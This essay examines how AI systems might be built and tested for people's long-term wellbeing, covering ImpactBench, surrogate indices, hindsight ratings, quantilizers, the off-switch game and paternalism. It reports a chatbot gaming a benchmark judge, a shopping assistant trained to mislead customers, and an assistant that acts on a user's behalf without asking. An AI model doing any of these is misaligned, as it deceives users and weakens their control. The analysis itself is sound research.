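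Multiplying also makes the ranking depend on where the scale starts. Suppose one life scores 1 for pleasure and 9 for friendship, and another scores 3 and 4. The second has the higher product, by 12 to 9. If every score were 5 points higher, the first would have the higher product, by 84 to 72. A happy hermit who scores 0 for friendship also scores 0 overall, so the system could raise his score only by finding him friends. A rule that maximises whichever part is lowest has a similar fault. If an incurable illness keeps a man's health at 2, improving any other part of his life beyond 2 doesn't raise his overall score.

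### Mixing theories of wellbeing

A designer who can't decide between theories of wellbeing could combine them. Stuart Armstrong's *Very different, very adequate outcomes* (2019) imagines an AI that maximises

U(q) = q·Uₚ + (1 − q)·Uₕ

Here Uₚ represents a person's preferences, Uₕ her pleasure, and q is a number between 0 and 1. Armstrong argues that any q from 5% to 95% would lead to an acceptable future, though these futures would be very different. At 5%, she would generally be happy, and the AI would follow her preferences when they didn't make her unhappy. At 95%, it would satisfy any preference that didn't cause her huge misery. He thinks only the ends of the range are dangerous. Near 0, she is happy but the AI ignores her wishes, and near 1, she might get everything she wants and still be miserable.

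The proposal is attractive because nobody has to settle which theory is true. A commenter objected that if a q of 0 is a disaster, 5% may be too close to it. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose Uₚ and Uₕ each run from 0 to 10 and compete for the same resources, so that their squares can add up to at most 100. With q at 5%, the AI would give her 9.99 units of pleasure and 0.53 of preference satisfaction, about a twentieth of the maximum. A weighted product would give her 9.7 and 2.2. With a weighted sum, if each extra unit of pleasure meant one less unit of preference satisfaction, any q below 50% would give her no preference satisfaction. The safe range for q therefore depends on how the two trade off and on the units, since 5% has no fixed meaning until someone puts pleasure and preferences on a common scale.

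Armstrong agreed that his argument was handwavy and said that a smooth minimum, a formula that mostly follows the lowest score, might work better. But he argued that q has no correct value. People care about both things, and they seem to mind losing one of them much more than they would enjoy having extra of the other. This is a reasonable argument for avoiding extreme values of q, but it doesn't show which values are too extreme.

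### Testing chatbots for flourishing

Developers can use a broad list of goods to test a chatbot as well as to direct one. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) collects 809 criteria from 26 sets of tests. Of these, 460 describe good behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe bad behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use. One of the 26 sets is HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built because they worry that people who delegate more decisions to AI will lose control of their futures.

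For each of the 809 criteria, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model played the user for up to six turns, and a third judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten chatbots this way produced 48,540 conversations. The chatbots showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the bad behaviour in 53.1%.

| Area | Good behaviour shown | Bad behaviour avoided |
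|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The chatbots were weakest at supporting users' learning and agency. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay, which it called "ready to paste in". It later refused to make up citations. A mood score would not have shown this failure, because the student presumably felt relieved.

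The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots behave badly in ordinary use. Experts who reviewed 86 of the conversations thought 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot. The judgements are also debatable. A majority of outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but on four criteria that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. On one set of seven criteria about intruding on people's planning, no chatbot passed in any conversation, which could mean every chatbot is bad or the criteria are too strict.

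### What training on the benchmark would do

A developer could turn ImpactBench into an objective by using its judge as a reward model. This would probably help at first, because the chatbot would flatter people less, stop using pet names and ask students more questions. The chatbot also couldn't score well by refusing every request, since it would pass all 349 criteria about bad behaviour but fail nearly all of the other 460.

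With more training, the chatbot would learn what the judge rewards. In one scenario, a user is choosing between a design course and a programming course, and the chatbot passes if it invites them to weigh the options. The easiest way to pass is to recommend a course and add "What matters most to you?" The judge sees only the conversation, so its score can't reflect whether the user thought hard about the question or ignored it. The judge also makes mistakes, and training would favour answers that score well because of them, as it does with any reward model.

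The chatbot might also start teaching people who don't want to learn, because several criteria penalise doing a user's work for them. That makes sense for a student, but a nurse who wants a letter to her landlord just needs the letter. A chatbot that couldn't always tell the two apart would risk fewer penalties by tutoring both.

The most important limitation is that the benchmark measures how the chatbot behaves, not how the user's life goes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they can't know the long-term consequences of the behaviours they measured. Researchers could randomly assign people to high-scoring and low-scoring chatbots for a year and see which group was doing better. Until someone does this, the benchmark is more useful as a check on chatbots that developers have trained in other ways than as a training target, especially if some of the scenarios stay secret. Once a developer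 trains on every criterion, a high score is no longer independent evidence.

### Predicting long-term effects

A broad measure can still be a short-term one. Stray and colleagues list optimising for long-term outcomes among the open problems for recommender systems, and the main obstacle is the wait. Economists have a method for shortening it, the surrogate index, which Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang described in 2019. It works like this:

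1. Take a group of people whom researchers have already followed for years, and learn how well a set of early measures predicts the later outcome.
2. Run a short experiment on the new product and collect the same early measures.
3. Use the relationship from step 1 to predict each participant's later outcome. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

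Athey and her co-authors tried this on a Californian job-training programme. They could estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years using employment in the first year and a half. For a chatbot, the early measures might include mood, sleep and time with friends, and the outcome might be flourishing five years later. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measuring early changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. They also suggest "scaffolded success", where the AI helps someone finish a task and learn to do it alone next time.

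A good index would have kept the coaching app from telling the nursing student to quit when his weekly scores fell. If past students with falling scores and rising skills had done well later, the index would have predicted a good outcome for him too.

But the method assumes that the product affects the later outcome only through the early measures, and that the relationship in the old data holds for the new product. The job-training programme probably came close to meeting both assumptions, because early and later employment are much the same kind of thing, but mood and flourishing are less alike.

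### When the prediction has the wrong sign

Suppose a company adds a late-night companion mode to its chatbot, and users' mood rises by 1 point. In the old data, people whose mood was 1 point higher went on to score 0.5 points higher for flourishing, so the index predicts a gain of 0.5. But the new mode also takes up evenings that users would have spent with friends, and this directly lowers their later flourishing by 0.8. The true effect is

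0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The change improves an early measure that is associated with better outcomes, yet it makes the outcome worse. The company would keep the new mode because good data appeared to support it.

In a well-known medical case, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of two such drugs or a placebo, and included only people whose heartbeats the drugs had already improved. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

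Something similar could easily happen with chatbots. In the old data, people's moods mostly improved because of things like friends and satisfying work, which also helped them later. A chatbot can improve someone's mood without any of those. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used either a more sycophantic or a less sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. Those who used the more sycophantic one ended up less satisfied with in-person contact and more likely to return to the chatbot. An index based on mood or return visits could have missed the first effect.

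The company could add time with friends to its index. If the new mode reduced that time enough to predict a loss of 0.8, the index would be correct. This fixes only one omission, and it works only if the loss appears before the test ends. It also makes sense for the company to follow a small group of users for years and check whether the index's past predictions came true. But those checks would only cover changes the company had already made. A system that searches for high index scores will favour new changes that raise mood in unusual ways, and the old relationship between mood and wellbeing is least reliable in those cases.

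### Ratings given in hindsight

Chatbot developers could keep using ratings but collect them later. The man who wanted to send his sister an angry message preferred a flattering answer that felt 2 points better than the candid one at the time but left him 3 points worse off afterwards. If he rated the two answers a year later and counted both effects, the candid one would score 1 point higher.

Waiting a year for every rating would be far too slow. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and four colleagues proposed simulating the consequences instead, in a method called RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). After the chatbot gives its advice, a language model generates a plausible account of what happens next, and the rater sees this before giving a score. The score is then used in training as usual.

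Their experiments used chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings taught the shopping assistant to mislead customers about what products could do, so customers were pleased with the conversation and then bought the wrong thing. Training on hindsight ratings largely avoided this and produced chatbots that did more for users' actual goals. The researchers also argue that the simulation can come from the chatbot's own model of the world. Even an imperfect simulation helps, because the rater no longer has to rely on expectations the chatbot created in conversation.

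This is direct evidence that the timing of a rating can change what a chatbot learns. But nobody can simulate the outcome of a quarrel between a brother and sister nearly as well as the outcome of a purchase, where a shopper finds out whether her new television has the feature she wanted as soon as she plugs it in. If a simulation showed the angry man only half of his loss, he would still prefer the flattering answer.

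Real hindsight has different faults from simulated hindsight. When people look back on an experience, they neglect how long it lasted, and someone whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief may still rate the chatbot highly a year later. Simulated hindsight has an advantage here because the person rating the outcome hasn't lived through it and can still be horrified by it.

### Choosing among the better options

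A developer can make the system pursue its score less hard instead of improving the score itself. In 2016, the computer scientist Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which does this. It starts with a base distribution, which describes how often each possible action would occur if, for example, ordinary people were choosing. It ranks the actions by their score, then picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution instead of always taking the best action.

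Cross and colleagues' railway junction example of a catastrophic proxy is also a good test for a quantilizer. Two trains are approaching the junction. Letting both go straight is worth 0.9 to people, turning one is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both causes a crash, worth 0. The machine's objective has the same values, except that the crash is worth 1. A maximiser therefore crashes the trains. Suppose human signallers let both trains go straight 60% of the time and cause a crash once in a million. A quantilizer with q = 10% ranks the crash first, but crashes make up only a millionth of the distribution, and letting both go straight fills the rest of the top 10%. It crashes the trains with probability 0.000001 / 0.1, or one in 100,000, and otherwise makes the best choice.

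A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as its base distribution to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm that the people it imitates would cause. This is a strong guarantee against electrodes and paralysed faces, because hardly anyone chooses them for someone else.

A quantilizer does not reliably avoid ordinary short-term pleasure, because people choose it all the time. Suppose people spend 10% of their evenings on things that feel wonderful and leave them worse off, and the score ranks those evenings highest. A quantilizer with q = 10% would then choose such an evening every night. Imitating people's calmer choices might help, but the developer would have to decide which choices those are.

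Small risks also add up. If signallers face this choice 100 times a day, they cause a crash about every 27 years, while the quantilizer would cause one in under three years. A larger q would make it safer but less useful, until at q = 1 it does exactly what the signallers do.

### A system that isn't sure what we want

A system that is uncertain about its goal could also have a reason to hold back. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues analysed this idea using the "off-switch game", in which a machine can act or let a person decide whether it should.

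For example, suppose an assistant could accept a job in another city on a man's behalf. It estimates a 70% chance that the move would make him better off by 10 units and a 30% chance that it would make him worse off by 20. Accepting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit. If he knows whether the move would be good for him, asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 units, because he will turn down a bad move. An assistant that aims to make him better off will therefore ask him first, without a separate rule about permission.

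The argument depends on how well he judges his own wellbeing. If he gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

Asking him beats acting alone only while his error rate, e, is below 6/13, or about 46%. The assistant's confidence also matters. If he errs 20% of the time and the assistant is 95% sure that the move is good, asking is worth 7.4 and acting alone 8.5, so it accepts the job without telling him. People are often wrong about what will make them happy, so an assistant that knows the research on happiness may ask less often than we would like. It would do the same if its confidence were mistaken.

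Making an AI uncertain about what people want protects them from its mistakes, but not if it becomes confident in a wrong estimate. Uncertainty also helps little if the AI can influence what people say they want.

### Wellbeing as a minimum

Wellbeing doesn't have to be the thing a system maximises. The artificial conscience from *Happiness*, which penalises harmful actions, works alongside some other goal. Many systems estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the reward they expect if they take it. The conscience predicts the action's effect on wellbeing, W(a), and adjusts the Q-value like this:

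Q′(a) = Q(a) − γ if W(a) < τ, and Q′(a) = Q(a) otherwise

The threshold τ is the lowest acceptable wellbeing, and γ is the penalty subtracted from an option's Q-value if its predicted wellbeing falls below τ. Suppose a travel assistant earns commission, and a man who is already in debt asks it for ideas. An expensive cruise on credit has a Q-value of 12 and a predicted wellbeing of −6. A cheap weekend away has a Q-value of 5 and a predicted wellbeing of 1. If τ is −2 and γ is 10, the cruise's adjusted score is 2, so the assistant suggests the weekend. If γ is only 5, the cruise scores 7 and the assistant suggests it instead. The penalty has to be larger than the most the system could gain by choosing an option below the threshold.

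This removes the incentive to search for whatever produces the most pleasure, because a wellbeing of 100 gives the assistant no more reward than a wellbeing of −1. The assistant still has an incentive to find harmful actions that the model wrongly scores above −2. But exploiting the model's error about one cruise is a more limited danger than redesigning human life around such errors.

A 2021 experiment by Dan Hendrycks and several co-authors offers some support. It tested an artificial conscience in 25 text adventure games, where players can steal from or attack other characters. AI players with the conscience did fewer immoral things and got about as far in the games as those without it. But the conscience assessed whether actions were wrong, not how they would change anyone's wellbeing.

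The rule is weakest against slow harm. A threshold of −2 for each action allows an unlimited number of actions at −1, so an app that makes every evening slightly worse for ten years would never trigger the penalty. The developer could apply the threshold to the total effect instead, but then the model has to predict how ten years of use will affect someone. Surrogate indices have the same problem.

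### Leaving the definition to the person

All these remedies require someone to decide what wellbeing is, even if only to set the threshold. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide. They distinguish consented guidance, where a user authorises the AI to help align her immediate actions with her own higher goals, from imposition, where somebody else sets those goals or enforces them on her behalf. Someone who wants an assistant that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

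Consent is easiest to respect when people give it in advance. Suppose a man tells his assistant in January to talk him out of ordering wine on weeknights. At eleven one night in March, he tells it to drop the subject and order a bottle. The rule is useless if the assistant always follows his latest instruction, but he can never change his mind if it always follows the first. A sensible compromise is to let him cancel the rule, but only from the next morning. The time limits in the digital addiction experiment worked in much the same way, and most people who could set them chose to do so.

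Most people never give an assistant instructions like that, so a developer needs a default. A popular candidate is reflective endorsement, under which an influence is acceptable if the person would approve of it if she knew about it and thought it over calmly. This allows the trainer to nudge a tired woman off her sofa, and it probably rules out flattery, since few people would knowingly agree to be flattered into a quarrel. It can also be used for people with different theories of wellbeing, because a hedonist and a perfectionist can endorse different kinds of help.

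But the developer usually can't wait for the person to reflect, so the AI has to predict what she would endorse. That prediction is as hard to check as one about her informed desires, though it helps to ask her sometimes. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use its memory to distinguish a user's long-term projects from her passing impulses and give the projects priority. This could be very helpful if she can see and correct the assistant's record of her projects. Otherwise, the assistant may serve projects it has invented.

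### What the developers have written

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reliance on the model as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and that is fine unless she has said she wants to improve her skills or Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't good for her. When people come for emotional support, Claude should give it and also care about whether they have other sources of support.

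OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. It ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. It tells the model not to flatter people, and a section added in October 2025 discourages behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Anthropic's document relies more on the model's judgement and OpenAI's more on who may instruct it to do what, but neither treats pleasing the user in the moment as enough.

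Written principles let outsiders compare a chatbot's behaviour with what its developer said it wanted. Models from both companies did better than most others on ImpactBench. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided bad behaviour in 68.4% of the relevant conversations and Claude Opus 5 in 59.8%, compared with 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. We can't tell whether the documents caused this, because the companies differ in many other ways. Across all ten models, chatbots avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7% of the relevant conversations. Some of those invitations may have been harmless offers of further help, but a company that hopes people won't become reliant on its product should want to know which ones were.

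The public had little say in most of this. Laukkonen and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 1,000 people, chosen to be demographically representative, helped draft principles for one of Anthropic's models. The model trained on them was less biased than before and performed equally well on standard tests. OpenAI later surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec, though it rejected some suggestions as too risky. These exercises make the choice of defaults more legitimate, but they don't show that the defaults are good for anyone, because a representative group can be wrong about wellbeing too.

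### Paternalism or serving impulses

A chatbot that considers people's long-term interests will sometimes resist their requests. Critics call this paternalism, and they have several good points. The chatbot has very little information about most of its users. It is more persuasive than a leaflet, and harder to argue with than a friend whose own life you can see. A mistake about what is good for people would affect millions of users in the same way, whereas human advisers make different mistakes. If autonomy is itself part of a good life, as *Happiness* argues is plausible, overriding someone's choice does them some harm even when the advice is right.

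A developer who gives people whatever they ask for still influences them. If training rewards approval, the chatbot already pushes users towards whatever they approve of quickly, including flattery and finished essays. Users didn't choose this influence and usually don't know about it. A system that serves their impulses favours what they want tonight over what they want from their lives, so it is no more neutral than one that occasionally objects.

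How far a chatbot should go to prevent regret depends on how often people would regret getting what they ask for, and on how much it interferes. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant, late at night, to help them resign. Twenty would regret resigning and lose 10 units of wellbeing each, while the other eighty would lose 5 units each if the assistant refused. The total loss is 200 units if it helps everyone and 400 if it refuses everyone. Asking once whether they would rather sleep on it annoys each person by half a unit and persuades half of the twenty to wait, so the total loss is 50 + 100 = 150. Asking is therefore the best of the three policies. If only five people would regret resigning, the loss would be 50 from helping everyone and 75 from asking, so the assistant should write the letter without asking.

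Giving information, asking a question and suggesting a delay all leave the decision with the person, so they are much easier to justify than refusing or secretly steering her. Secretly steering her is the worst option, even when it works, because she can't object to something she hasn't noticed. Refusal is reasonable when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, as when someone with an eating disorder asks for help fasting for a week, although some people will still say the choice is hers.

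The simulated student's essay is harder than either of these cases. The judge in ImpactBench marked Claude down for writing it, although the student had asked for it. If she took the course to learn psychology, she would probably wish later that Claude had made her do the work. If the course was compulsory and she was spending her time on a novel, she might still be grateful ten years later. Claude could have asked her which it was, but the essay was due that night, so she had a good reason to say whatever would get it written.
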